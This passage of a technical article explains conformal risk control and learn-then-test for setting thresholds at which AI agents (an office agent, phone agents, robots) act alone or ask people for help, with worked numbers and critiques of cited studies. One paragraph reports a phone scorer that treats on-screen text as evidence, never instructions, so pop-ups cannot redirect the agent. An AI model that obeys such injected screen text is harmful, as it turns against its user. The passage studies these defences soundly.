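With 999 cases and α = 0.005, the expected loss would lie between 0.003 and 0.005. The lower limit additionally requires that the cases are independent draws from one source, that losses are never negative, and that no single threshold has a positive probability of being the point where a case's loss jumps. In practice, the last condition means fine-grained scores with few ties and a threshold that can take any value. The company's list of five thresholds violates this condition, so the company may leave more than 0.002 of its budget unused. The lower limit also can't hold if the agent is so safe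 that full autonomy would stay under budget.

Bai and Ramdas (2026) recover some of the waste in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*. They consider every complete sample of n + 1 cases that could have occurred, and for each sample they calculate the loss that CRC would incur if each case in turn were the new one. The average of those losses is often below α, and they use the difference to choose less cautious settings. The resulting rule is never more cautious than CRC and keeps the same guarantee. On an image-classification task with only 50 calibration cases and a target of 15%, the average loss rose from 14.21% to 14.95%, and the average number of labels in each set of possible labels fell from 10.77 to 8.92. The gain is mostly due to the small sample. With 999 cases and scores that rarely tie, the office agent could recover at most 0.002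 of expected loss.

### How many cases a budget needs

Even if the agent did no harm in the calibration set, the rule would still require B/(n + 1) ≤ α, so the smallest budget that n cases can support is B/(n + 1). With B = 1, a budget of 0.005 needs at least 199 cases before the agent may act alone.

Suppose the company decides that an irreversible error costs 1,000 instead of 100 and still accepts 0.5 per action. The budget becomes α = 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005, and the smallest usable calibration set grows from 199 cases to 1,999, about twice the 999 the company has. It needs that many even if none of them contains a loss, because with 999 calibration cases plus the new one, the allowance for the new case is 1,000/1,000 = 1 per action in cost units, double the budget of 0.5.

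Actual losses further increase the number of cases needed. If errors kept occurring at the rates in the table, τ = 0.2 would pass with about 2,020 cases and τ = 0.4 with about 2,220. No number of cases would be enough for τ = 0.6, because one irreversible error per 999 actions now adds an average loss of about 1 per action by itself.

A cleverer rule can't get below this floor. Suppose 999 of 1,000 cases are harmless and one is a disaster with a loss of 1, and each is equally likely to be the new case. When the disaster is the new case, the developer sees only the 999 harmless ones. If the rule then lets the agent act, the expected loss is 1/1,000, which is over a budget of 0.0005. So any rule that keeps the guarantee for every exchangeable source, and doesn't pick thresholds at random, has to make the agent ask after 999 harmless cases. The agent can act only if the developer collects more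 cases, raises the budget or lowers the worst loss the agent can cause alone.

### When the loss can fall as the threshold rises

The third step of the proof requires a loss that never falls as τ rises. Adding a penalty for questions to the loss would violate this condition. So would limiting the harm rate among the actions the agent takes, instead of among all the actions it proposes, because that rate can fall when a higher τ lets the agent take more harmless actions.

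Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, studies the same kind of limit for image classifiers that may decline to answer. For an agent, the corresponding loss is 0 for a harmless action, 1 for a harmful one and α for a question. The average loss is at most α exactly when the harm rate among executed actions is at most α. For a harmless case, the loss drops from α to 0 when τ passes the case's score, so the third step of the proof fails.

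Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that for some losses that can fall as τ rises, the expected loss under CRC can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the budget. For example, suppose 200 settings each do harm in half of all cases, independently of one another, and one setting never does harm. The developer has 20 calibration cases and a budget of 30%, so a setting passes if it did harm in at most 5 of the 20. Each bad setting has about a 2% chance of passing. With 200 of them, at least one almost certainly passes, the developer deploys it, and the expected loss is 49%. When losses can only rise with τ, this kind of bad luck is limited, because a loose threshold can't pass unless every stricter one does too. This is also why a finer list of candidates has no downside in the office example.

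With 100 calibration cases instead of 20, each bad setting would have about a one in 60,000 chance of passing, and the problem would practically vanish. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, turned this observation into a general result. If the developer chooses among m settings and the cases are independent, the expected loss exceeds α by at most

$$D = B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}} + \frac{B}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2m)}},$$

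provided that the most cautious setting has an expected loss within the budget. Calibrating to α − D instead of α restores the original limit, if the most cautious setting meets this stricter target. They also proved that no general argument about the CRC rule can make the excess shrink faster than this as n grows.

The correction is small enough for budgets of 10% or 20% when there are thousands of cases. With 100 settings and 10,000 cases, it is about 0.018. It is far too large for the office agent, where five thresholds and 999 cases give a D of 0.041, eight times the budget. The company would need roughly 68,000 cases to bring D down to 0.005. This is partly because the formula doesn't account for how rarely large losses occur. Aldirawi and colleagues also derive versions that use the measured variance, which should work better for rare harms.

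An older repair, which needs no extra cases, replaces each case's loss at τ with the highest loss it has at τ or at any stricter threshold. This running maximum can't fall as the threshold loosens, so the standard proof applies, and since the true loss is never larger, the limit holds for the true loss too. But the running maximum can discard most of what the developer wanted to measure. Suppose the company counted each question as a loss of 0.05. At the strictest threshold, every action would have a loss of at least 0.05. The running maximum would carry that loss to every other threshold, so no threshold would meet a budget of 0.005.

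Aldirawi and colleagues compared the repairs on object detection in photographs, using a loss that combined missed objects and a penalty for too many detections. They used 2,500 calibration images and a target of 0.33. Uncorrected CRC kept 5.1 detections per image on average, the running maximum kept 12.6, and their correction kept 8.7. CRC guarantees only the average loss, which was close to the target without correction, but the loss exceeded the target in 48% of the random splits. Their correction cut this to about 1%. However, they couldn't confirm that the most cautious setting met the stricter target that their guarantee requires.

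Angelopoulos splits the CRC proof into two parts, showing that a stable rule controls the risk and that a loss that never falls as τ rises is one way to get stability. A rule is stable if leaving one case out of the data hardly changes the loss on that case. The developer can estimate any rule's instability by resampling the calibration set, then subtract the estimate from the budget. For an image classifier with 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% accuracy target, the estimate was 0.006, and CRC without any correction ended slightly below 90%. For a tumour-detection task with 500 cases, the estimate was 0.00007. These corrections are far smaller than the worst-case formula suggests, but there is no proof yet that the resampling estimate is reliable. An estimate of 0.006 would also use up the office agent's entire budget.

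For a budget this small, it is better to keep a loss that only rises with τ and deal with the burden of questions separately.

### Graded severity in a test with language models

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, applied CRC with severity grades instead of yes-or-no labels. They used PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of prompts, each with two replies. Annotators had marked which reply was more helpful and graded how badly each violated safety, from 0 to 3. Overman and Bayati kept the 3,552 prompts on which the two replies had different grades and the more helpful one wasn't the safer one.

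A language model, GPT-4.1, scored the replies for helpfulness, with instructions to ignore safety. If one reply outscored the other by a wide enough margin, the system chose it. Otherwise the system deferred to a simulated safety judge, which always picked the reply with the lower severity grade. One minus the difference in scores serves as the risk score. The loss is the severity of the chosen reply minus that of the safer one, so it is zero whenever the judge decides. Each of the 30 runs used 500 prompts for calibration and 500 others for testing.

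| Risk budget | Average severity loss | Prompts sent to the judge | Chose the more helpful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 0.676 | 0% | 51.9% |
| 0.60 | 0.571 | 19.0% | 47.5% |
| 0.40 | 0.379 | 51.8% | 39.3% |
| 0.20 | 0.161 | 82.2% | 27.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.080 | 91.8% | 21.4% |
| Judge only | 0 | 100% | 15.6% |

The average loss stayed within every budget and was well below most of them, by more than the theory would allow if the scores were fine-grained. The most likely reason is that the model's scores cluster at round numbers, so a small change in the threshold moves many prompts across it at once.

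The last column shows a weakness in the set-up. On its own, the model picked the more helpful reply 51.9% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. Its lead was also a poor guide to harm. At a budget of 0.20, the judge saw 82.2% of prompts and the remaining loss was 0.161. Sending the same share of prompts to the judge at random would have left a loss of only about 0.120, and random routing does better at every budget in the table. This makes sense because the more helpful reply to these prompts is usually the harmful one, so the model was most confident where the judge was needed most. Overman and Bayati do report that, at equal severity, their system chose the more helpful reply up to 3.7 percentage points more often than random routing did. But asking for help less often within the same harm budget requires a risk score that tracks harm.

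Their formula also contains a small error. It adds 1 for the unseen case, but the difference between two severity grades can reach 3, so B has to be 3 unless the grades are divided by the largest one. With 500 cases, this understates the correction by 0.004, which is trivial against a budget of 0.10 but nearly all of the office agent's budget of 0.005.

### A gate on phone actions

Feng and colleagues' phone system is closer to the office agent because it gates actions rather than answers. It uses the rule above with every harm weighted 1. In a test on 1,075 recorded actions with a budget of 5%, CRC set τ at 0.952. The system executed 89.95% of the actions, and 2.42% of all actions were both executed and harmful. Fixed thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 led to less harm (0.56% to 1.86%) and slightly less autonomy.

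The scorer normally treats text on the screen as evidence and never as instructions, so that a pop-up can't redirect the agent. Without this protection, CRC had to lower the threshold τ a long way, to 0.378, to stay within the same budget. The harm rate was 4.19%, nearly the same as with the protection.

The main test used 150 harmful phone tasks that people wrote separately from the calibration data. Without the gate, a phone model called AutoGLM executed harmful actions in 3.58% of steps. With the gate, it did so in 4.37% of steps, so the gate did not reduce harm. Goal achievement, as Feng and colleagues call it, rose from 44% to 80%, which they present as the main benefit.

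The paper's appendix defines goal achievement as the share of steps that the phone executed, so a rise from 44% to 80% would mean that the phone acted more often, not that more tasks succeeded. The same goes for GPT-5's 37.5%. Even this definition doesn't fit all of the reported numbers, because harm per executed step can't be lower than harm per step overall, yet the figures for GPT-5 are 0.34% per executed step and 0.40% overall. A test on 20 ordinary tasks gives better evidence of task completion. AutoGLM completed 6 alone and 8 with the gate, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-5 completed 11.

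A gate that only holds actions back can't add harm to a fixed list of proposed actions, so if the harm rate rose, the two systems must have proposed different actions or handled them differently. One likely cause is the third model, which decides what happens to a held-back action. When Feng and colleagues measured the gate by itself at τ = 0.952, the phone executed 89.95% of actions and the harm rate was 2.42%. With the third model at the same threshold, the figures were 93.30% and 5.67%, which is over the 5% budget. If the third model released the extra 3.35 points of executed actions, almost all of them were harmful, because harm rose by 3.25 points. A simple rule-based replacement for the third model shows the same pattern, with 6.61 points more execution and 6.42 points more harm.

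The guarantee covers neither problem, because it assumes that held-back actions cause no harm and that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration set. Tasks written separately to be harmful are not exchangeable with that set, so a 4.37% harm rate on them neither confirms nor refutes the 5% limit.

The interruption rate also depended heavily on the test. On 150 ordinary tasks that the team wrote to match the harmful ones, the system intervened in 0.42% of steps, compared with 19.23% on the harmful tasks. On MobileRisk, a public benchmark from another group, it caught 76% of the risky cases but also flagged 54% of the safe ones. An operator who wants to know how often the agent will ask should measure it on their own traffic.

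They should also calibrate on the final outcome of each action, after every later stage. A harmful action that a second model or an employee lets through then counts at its full weight, and the CRC rule and its proof apply unchanged. If the later stages release too many harmful actions, no threshold will satisfy the rule, and the company will learn that before it deploys the agent.

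## Testing thresholds for a guarantee that holds with stated confidence

The guarantee of conformal risk control holds on average over calibration sets, but the company collects only one set and may use the resulting threshold for a year. Suppose that at τ = 0.6 the office agent makes an irreversible error on 0.6% of all proposed actions, and no other errors. Its true average loss is then 0.006, above the budget of 0.005. CRC still accepts τ = 0.6 if the 999 calibration cases contain at most four of these errors, which is true of more than a quarter of possible calibration sets. The guarantee holds on average because other sets lead to stricter thresholds, but a company whose set led CRC to accept τ = 0.6 stays over budget until it recalibrates.

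A larger calibration set reduces the effect of this kind of bad luck. When Angelopoulos and colleagues tested CRC with 4,000 images and a 10% target, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points across random splits, less than half that in their tumour task with 1,000 images. Even so, an operator can't learn from CRC how likely their own threshold is to be over budget.

Learn-then-test (LTT), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Learn then Test*, does. Its guarantee is

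$$P\big(\text{true average loss at the chosen } \tau \le \alpha\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where the probability is over the draw of the calibration set and the operator picks δ in advance. With δ = 0.1, at most one calibration set in ten leads to a threshold that is really over budget.

### A test for each threshold

The developer first writes down a grid of candidate thresholds. For each one, LTT uses the calibration cases to test the null hypothesis that the true average loss exceeds α, and the test produces a p-value. If the null hypothesis is true, the p-value is 0.05 or less with probability at most 0.05, and the same holds for any other level. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the threshold's true average loss is at most α.

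For losses between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value:

$$p(\tau) = \min\Big( e^{-n\,h(\min(\hat R,\, \alpha),\ \alpha)},\ \ e \cdot P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n, \alpha) \le \lceil n \hat R \rceil\big) \Big),$$

$$h(a, b) = a \ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

Here $\hat R$ is the average loss over the n calibration cases at τ, and Bin(n, α) is the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. The function h is zero when a and b are equal and grows as the observed average falls further below the budget. Each term is an upper limit on the chance of seeing an average this low if the true average were over budget, so the smaller term is too.

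At τ = 0.4, the losses of the office agent's 999 cases add up to 0.5, so $\hat R$ = 0.5/999 = 0.0005005. Then

$$h = 0.0005005 \ln\frac{0.0005005}{0.005} + 0.9994995 \ln\frac{0.9994995}{0.995} = -0.001152 + 0.004510 = 0.003358.$$

Multiplying by 999 gives 3.354, and $e^{-3.354}$ is 0.035. For the other term, 0.5 rounds up to 1. The chance of at most one head in 999 tosses of a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time is 0.040, and multiplying by e gives 0.109. The p-value is the smaller of the two results, 0.035.

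| τ | Asks for help | Sum of losses | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.009 |
| 0.4 | 30% | 0.5 | 0.035 |
| 0.6 | 15% | 2.4 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 5% | 6.7 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 14 | 1 |

### From p-values to certified thresholds

If the company accepted every threshold with a p-value of at most 0.1, each bad threshold would have up to a 10% chance of being accepted, and the chance of accepting at least one could exceed 10%. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing δ by the number of candidates. With five thresholds, each p-value has to be at most 0.02, and the chance that any bad one passes is at most 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. Only τ = 0.2 passes, and at that threshold the agent asks for help on about half of its actions.

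Fixed-sequence testing makes better use of the data. The company tests the thresholds in order from the strictest, compares each p-value with the full δ of 0.1, and stops at the first failure. The thresholds 0.2 and 0.4 pass and 0.6 fails, so the company does not test 0.8 or 1.0.

This procedure needs no correction for the number of thresholds tested. It can certify a threshold whose true loss is over budget only if it certifies the first such threshold in the order, and the probability of that is at most 0.1.

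LTT therefore certifies τ = 0.4, compared with 0.6 under CRC, which raises help requests from 15% to 30% of cases. CRC allows the losses of the 999 cases to total 4, while LTT allows just over 1, or one irreversible error and about five minor ones. The lower limit protects against an unlucky calibration set. If the true loss at τ = 0.6 were 0.006, as in the opening example, LTT would certify that threshold for fewer than 2% of calibration sets.

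More data would restore most of the lost autonomy. If errors kept occurring at the rates in the calibration set, τ = 0.6 would pass with about 2,750 cases. The test also requires a larger minimum calibration set than CRC. Even if no case has any loss, the p-value is $(1-\alpha)^n$, so a budget of 0.005 requires at least 460 cases instead of 199. Cutting δ from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles that minimum to 919, and halving the budget has about the same effect.

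### What to fix beforehand and what to choose afterwards

The grid and the order of testing can't depend on the calibration data. With many bad settings, one almost always passes by luck, as in the earlier example with 200, and a developer who calculated all the p-values and tested the smallest first would certify it. For a single threshold, the obvious order is from strict to loose, which requires no data. The grid can consist of round numbers or of scores from cases outside the calibration set.

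Once the tests are done, the company can use any certified threshold, because the guarantee covers all of them at once. With probability at least 0.9, none of them is bad. The company can therefore pick the one with the fewest help requests, counting those requests on the same 999 cases. It could also run the agent at 0.2 while a new bookkeeper settles in and move to 0.4 later without another test.

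The loss doesn't have to rise with τ either. CRC's proof compares a case's loss at two thresholds, but LTT tests each threshold on its own. LTT can therefore limit the loss per *executed* action, which CRC can't do without a correction. The calculation then uses only the cases on which the agent would have acted alone. At τ = 0.2 there are 500 of these, and with a budget of 0.005 per executed action the p-value is 0.104, so the sequence fails at its first step and the agent has to ask every time. With a budget of 0.01, the first three p-values are 0.009, 0.005 and 0.046, so LTT certifies thresholds up to 0.6. The p-value falls from τ = 0.2 to τ = 0.4 because the agent acts on 200 more cases, which add more evidence than their few errors take away.

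### The forerunner and a sharper p-value

LTT grew out of risk-controlling prediction sets, which Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) presented in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*. Their method calculates an upper confidence limit on the true loss at each threshold and loosens the threshold while that limit stays below α. This is fixed-sequence testing, because the limit is below α exactly when the p-value is below δ. The older method requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold loosens. The true loss therefore crosses the budget only once, so the developer doesn't need to fix a grid.

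Bates and colleagues already weighted losses by harm in their opening example, a system that reads brain scans and returns a set of possible diagnoses. Leaving out a stroke has a loss of 100, and leaving out "normal" has a loss of 0.1.

Bates and colleagues also compared several ways of calculating the upper limit. The Hoeffding–Bentkus formula is nearly exact when every loss is 0 or 1, though an exact binomial test is better still when the limit is on the number of severe errors alone. For graded losses the formula can be much too cautious, because it ignores how little the losses vary. Bates and colleagues recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas instead, which works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis that the true average loss is over the budget α. The bettor starts with 1 unit, wins a little on each case whose loss is below α and loses on each case above it. If the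 null hypothesis is true, the bets lose on average, so the chance that the bettor's total ever reaches 10 units is at most one in ten.

For the office agent, this bound would cut the p-value at τ = 0.4 from 0.035 to about 0.013, enough to pass even the Bonferroni limit of 0.02. At τ = 0.6, the result depends on where the one irreversible error falls in the order of cases. That error wipes out almost all the bettor's winnings, so the test passes if the error is among roughly the last 300 cases, when the fortune has already reached 10, and fails if it is near the middle. A company that uses this bound therefore also has to fix the order of its cases in advance, for example by date.

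As a rule of thumb, Bates and colleagues want the upper limit to be within 10% of the true loss. In their simulations this took around 1,000 cases for a loss of 10%, a few thousand for 1% and about 10,000 for 0.1%. The office agent's budget of 0.5% lies between 1% and 0.1%.

### Tests that count cases and tests that count runs

LTT assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from the source of future cases, a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability. Fifty invoices from one supplier, all with the same layout, are closer to one independent case than to fifty. *ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026) deals with this problem by counting questions generated from one template as a single case. In its system, a language model answers a multiple-choice question immediately if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise reasons first. Fixed-sequence testing sets the threshold,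 with δ = 0.05 and a limit on the error rate among the immediate answers.

With a 5% limit, Qwen3.5-27B answered 24.5% of 8,359 test questions immediately, and 3.9% of those answers were wrong. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B got no certified threshold at that limit, although the even smaller 4B model did. Ding and colleagues explain that the sequence starts with the model's most confident answers, so if some of these are wrong, the test stops before it certifies anything. LTT certified a threshold in ten of the 16 combinations of four models and four limits. In one of those ten, the error rate on new questions was 10.5% against a limit of 10%, which is unsurprising given a 5% chance of failure each time.

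Liu and colleagues apply LTT to whole robot tasks. Asking for help at one step changes what the robot faces at the next, so they can't work out from old logs what would have happened at another threshold. Instead, they run the robot on every calibration task once per candidate threshold and calculate a binomial p-value from the number of failed tasks. They then apply the Bonferroni correction and choose the certified threshold with the fewest requests for help. In simulation, the robot met its target success rate in 11 of 12 settings. In the other, it succeeded 78.9% of the time against a target of 80%, a shortfall that could be due to chance.

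In a more worrying comparison from the same experiments, Liu and colleagues calibrated two simpler uncertainty scores by the same procedure. As with the quantile rule, a poor score should only make the robot ask for help more often. But with a score based on visual similarity, the robot succeeded in 72.6% of tasks in one group, where the target was 80%. With 100 test runs per task, a gap of seven points is hard to explain by chance. It suggests that the calibration runs differed from the test runs in some way, or that the procedure had no certified threshold to choose from.

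Their robot also adds the expert's corrections to its memory, which changes how it behaves and makes the old threshold unreliable. They draw fresh calibration tasks after each update and divide δ among the rounds, which makes each test stricter. If the office company wanted an overall δ of 0.1 for twelve monthly calibrations, each would have to pass at 0.0083, and even τ = 0.2 would fail because its p-value is 0.0089. A company that recalibrates often may prefer to give each calibration its own δ of 0.1 and accept that one of the year's twelve thresholds may well be over budget.

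### Several limits and several settings

An operator may want to enforce more than one limit. Besides its weighted budget, the company might insist that the agent make an error of any kind on at most 4% of actions, because even minor errors annoy customers. For each threshold, LTT calculates a p-value for each limit and uses the largest. A threshold is bad if it breaks at least one limit. The p-value for that limit is rarely small, and the largest p-value is at least as large, so extra limits need no further correction.

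At τ = 0.4, the agent made 23 errors in 999 cases. Under a 4% limit, the binomial p-value is 0.002, so the larger of the two p-values is still 0.035 and the threshold passes. Under a 3% limit, the p-value is 0.11, so the sequence stops and only τ = 0.2 remains. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the same method to control three error rates of an object detector together. The additional limit could also cap how often the agent asks, although strict limits on both harm and questions may rule out every threshold.

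The order of testing is harder to choose when the agent has several settings. The office agent might have a threshold for payments, another for emails, and an amount above which it always asks. A grid over three settings easily contains thousands of combinations, and they have no single order from strict to loose. With 6,480 combinations, a Bonferroni correction would require about 2,200 cases without any loss to certify any of them at a budget of 0.005.

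Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, use part of the calibration data to find a good order for testing threshold combinations. They first look for the Pareto frontier, the combinations that no other combination beats on every goal at once. They sort these from lowest to highest estimated p-value, then run fixed-sequence testing on the rest of the data. The tests stay valid because the order is chosen using separate data.

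The experiments with Pareto testing searched 6,480 combinations of three settings that make a language model faster but less accurate, with a limit on the lost accuracy. On all five text tasks, Pareto testing found combinations that needed less computation than those found by the other methods that kept the guarantee. One of those methods, an earlier version of the idea, sorts combinations by p-value alone and so uses tests on ones that are safe but slow. Methods that skipped the correction for multiple tests exceeded the limit more often than the permitted 10%.

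*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) likewise uses multiple testing to choose a robot's settings, over whole sequences of steps, and looks for the settings that need the least clarification from people.

Splitting the data is wasteful when there is only one threshold to set. If the office company kept only half of its cases for testing, τ = 0.2 would barely pass, with a p-value of about 0.09, and τ = 0.4 would fail.

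### When the average promise is enough

CRC suits an operator that calibrates many times, because thresholds that are too loose and too strict average out. If a vendor calibrates the same agent separately for 500 customers, some will get a threshold that is too loose and others one that is too strict, but the average harm across all customers will be close to CRC's bound or below it. CRC also suits a company that recalibrates every few weeks on fresh cases, provided that no single error could ruin it. With a large calibration set, the choice between CRC and threshold testing hardly matters, since the two methods tend to pick similar thresholds.

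The office company, by contrast, has one calibration set and one agent. A guarantee that averages over the calibration sets it might have drawn could still leave it with a threshold that lets the agent leak confidential files too often, so LTT suits it better. LTT is also the better choice if the company has to show an insurer or a regulator, with stated confidence, that its particular threshold is within budget, or if the loss can fall as τ rises.

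With LTT, the company has to answer 150 extra questions per 1,000 actions. If it labelled about 1,750 more cases, it could probably certify τ = 0.6 and avoid those questions. If labelling a case takes as long as answering a question, the time saved would make up for the labelling after roughly 12,000 actions. Certification could still fail, because the true loss at 0.6 may be higher than the 0.0024 in the first sample, but the company would want to know that before loosening the threshold.

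LTT's guarantee doesn't limit how far over budget the loss can go for the unlucky 10% of calibration sets. For the office agent, the guarantee on the average loss also holds, because LTT's threshold is never above CRC's and the loss never falls as τ rises, but LTT's guarantee alone doesn't ensure this. An operator can check both guarantees by splitting the labelled cases at random many times, calibrating on one part and measuring the loss on the other. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) does this with 100 splits and reports the average risk separately from how stable the rule is across calibration samples. If the average loss is within budget but a third of the splits are over, the company should use LTT or collect more cases.

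## What a limit on average harm implies about severe harms

Conformal risk control and learn-then-test both give the office company a limit on average loss. The company worries most about confidential files being sent to customers, but a limit on the average over many kinds of error only loosely restricts how often that happens.

### From an average to a probability

Let L be the harm-weighted loss of a new case. If the agent carries out an action with a harm weight of w or more, L is at least w. In every other case, L is at least 0. The average of L is therefore at least w times the probability of such an action, and since the average is at most α,

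$$P(L \ge w) \le \frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

By Markov's inequality, a limit of α = 0.005 on average harm means the agent makes irreversible errors (w = 1) on at most 0.5% of proposed actions, moderate or worse errors on at most 5%, and errors of any kind on at most 50%.

Nothing stronger follows from the average alone, because very different agents can have the same average:

| Errors the agent makes alone | Per 10,000 proposed actions | Average loss |
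|---|---|---|
| Only minor | 5,000 | 0.005 |
| Only moderate | 500 | 0.005 |
| Only irreversible | 50 | 0.005 |

All three agents satisfy the company's limit. With the third, the company should expect 50 irreversible errors in 10,000 proposed actions, and the chance of at least one in 200 independent actions is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%. An agent that proposes 100 actions a day gets through 200 in two days. (Actions within one task depend on one another, so the chance per task needs its own calculation.)

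Under CRC, 50 and 63% are upper limits on averages over calibration sets. Variation in the true rate from set to set can only lower the average chance of at least one error. Under LTT, the figures hold for the company's own threshold with 90% confidence.

The company could limit irreversible errors more strictly by lowering α. A limit of one in 10,000 actions requires α = 0.0001, which also limits minor errors to one per 100 actions. The agent made two per 100 in the calibration data at τ = 0.4, so the company would have to choose a stricter threshold, and the agent would have to ask about many calendar bookings so that the company could limit leaked files. If errors kept occurring at the observed rates, the company would need about 20,000 calibration cases for CRC to accept even τ = 0.2.

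### How severity classes share one budget

For the office agent, the limit on average loss is one inequality in three error rates:

$$0.01\,p_{\text{minor}} + 0.1\,p_{\text{moderate}} + p_{\text{irreversible}} \le 0.005.$$

If the agent makes fewer errors of one kind, there is room for more of another.

This can make an improved agent more dangerous. Suppose the developer releases a new version that makes no minor or moderate errors but is no better at avoiding irreversible ones. At τ = 0.8, the total loss on the 999 calibration cases falls from 6.7 to 4, all from irreversible errors. The rule allows a total of at most 4, so CRC raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 when the company recalibrates. The agent now makes four irreversible errors per 999 actions instead of one.

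If the weights are right, the company has no reason to object. It decided how much harm to accept, and in exchange the agent acts alone on 950 actions instead of 850. But if nobody would have agreed to quadruple the irreversible errors to avoid 100 questions, then either the weights are wrong or the company needs a separate limit on irreversible errors.

An average can also hide severe errors inside a single case. In *Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation*, Gu, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied CRC to a model that suggests medications for hospital patients. When the model misses a drug that the patient received, the loss is between 0 and 1, depending on how far that drug is from the closest suggested one in a standard classification of medicines. With a limit of 0.25, the average loss on new patients was 0.244, but the average over roughly the worst-matched quarter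 of each patient's drugs was 0.625. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that distance in a classification isn't the same as clinical harm, but the average of any graded loss can hide larger losses in the same way.

### When weights move errors away from severe harm

Harm weights still set stricter limits on more severe errors. Under the weighted budget, the highest possible error rate falls from 50% for minor errors to 0.5% for irreversible ones, while a plain 10% limit on errors would permit irreversible errors on up to 10% of actions.

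Weighting errors by harm does not necessarily make the agent's errors milder. The office agent has one risk score and one threshold, so the weights don't affect how many errors of each kind it makes at a given threshold. They only affect which threshold the company picks, and a plain 6% limit on errors would have led to the same one.

Gu and colleagues found the same thing in their data. They matched plain error counting to the weighted rule, either by the average number of drugs suggested or by the share of correct drugs found. In both cases, the two rules picked the same threshold and gave identical suggestions. The weights help an operator choose a threshold and explain that choice, but they don't make the errors milder at a given level of autonomy.

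At the same α, weighting makes the agent less cautious because a weighted loss never exceeds a plain error count. A plain limit of 0.5% would allow at most 4 errors in the office data. The agent makes 5 even at τ = 0.2, so it would have to ask every time. A company that switches from plain to weighted errors without lowering α could end up with more errors of every kind.

Weights shift errors when they affect the risk score itself. In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) worked out which score lets a system act most usefully within a limit on average loss, given plenty of independent calibration cases. This score ranks cases by expected loss divided by the expected benefit of acting. If every action is equally useful, it ranks them by expected loss alone.

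Suppose a meeting invitation has a 30% chance of a minor error, with a loss of 0.01, and a payment has a 2% chance of an irreversible error, with a loss of 1. A score that estimates the chance of any harm ranks the invitation as riskier. A score that estimates expected loss ranks the payment as riskier, at 0.02 against 0.003 for the invitation. With the expected-loss score, the agent starts to act alone on invitations before payments as the company loosens the threshold. Feng and colleagues trained their phone scorer on yes-or-no harm labels, so adding weights only at calibration would change how many actions the phone executes but not which ones it executes first.

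Weights can also be used in the rule that chooses the action. Li and Yu (2026) did this for medical images in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*. Their system picks a set of possible diagnoses and an action, such as routine follow-up or urgent referral. They penalized harmful actions more heavily as the predicted probability of a severe condition increased. On chest X-rays, the share of severe cases that received a harmful action fell from 4.68% to 0.54%, averaged over ten calibration splits. On skin images, it fell from 1.84% to 0.66%.

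The improvement on X-rays came with a rise in the average modelled loss over all cases, which includes losses from unnecessary treatment and tests, from 0.391 to 1.181. Always choosing the safest action would have given an average loss of 2.935. The result also depended on the weights. The harm rate was 3.05% when Li and Yu halved the penalty for harmful actions on severe X-ray cases, and 0.55% when they doubled it.

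The office company could get a similar shift by setting separate thresholds for payments and calendar bookings, since the weights would then affect how it divides the budget between them.

### Harmful actions as a share of what

The limit applies to harm per proposed action, but people who read "at most 1% harm" often take it to mean 1% of the actions that the agent carried out. The two shares are related by

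$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{executed}) = \frac{P(\text{harmful and executed})}{P(\text{executed})}.$$

Suppose α is 1%, every harm has a weight of 1, and the agent executes one proposal in five. Of 10,000 proposals, it executes 2,000, and up to 100 of those may be harmful, which is 1% of the proposals but 5% of the executed actions.

Feng and colleagues make this mistake when they write that a user can set α to 0.01 so that on average "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". Their formula averages over all proposed actions, so this follows only if the phone executes every one. The error is small at the threshold they calibrated, where the harm rate was 2.42% over all actions and 2.7% over executed ones. The gap is larger for a more cautious agent. In their main test, a phone model called UI-TARS-1.5 executed about 55% of its steps, and its harm rate was 5.7% over all steps and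 11.8% over executed ones.

Li and Yu use a different share, the proportion of severe cases that end in a harmful action. The office data at τ = 0.6 gives very different numbers for the same single irreversible error, depending on the denominator:

| Irreversible errors as a share of | Observed | Highest share the budget permits |
|---|---|---|
| All 999 proposals | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| The 850 executed actions | 0.12% | 0.59% |
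| The 10 proposals that would have been irreversible errors | 10% | 50% |

The last column treats the observed proportions of executed and dangerous proposals as the true ones. The last row shows that the limit requires little of the risk model. About 1% of the agent's proposals would be irreversible errors, and the agent could carry out half of those errors and stay within the limit if it made no others. If only 0.4% of its proposals were such errors, it could carry out all of them.

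The company can't limit harm per executed action by running CRC on the executed cases alone. As *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) explains, selecting cases can break the exchangeability that CRC relies on. Here, the calibration cases helped set the selection threshold, but the new case didn't. The selected cases are still exchangeable if the selection rule treats the calibration cases and the new case the same way.

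Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, directly limit the average loss per executed action. Let L be the loss, and let A be 1 if the system acts and 0 otherwise. The average loss per executed action is then E[AL]/E[A], which is at most α exactly when the average of A(L − α) is at most zero. Apart from a constant, A(L − α) is the loss that Angelopoulos used for classifiers that may decline to answer.

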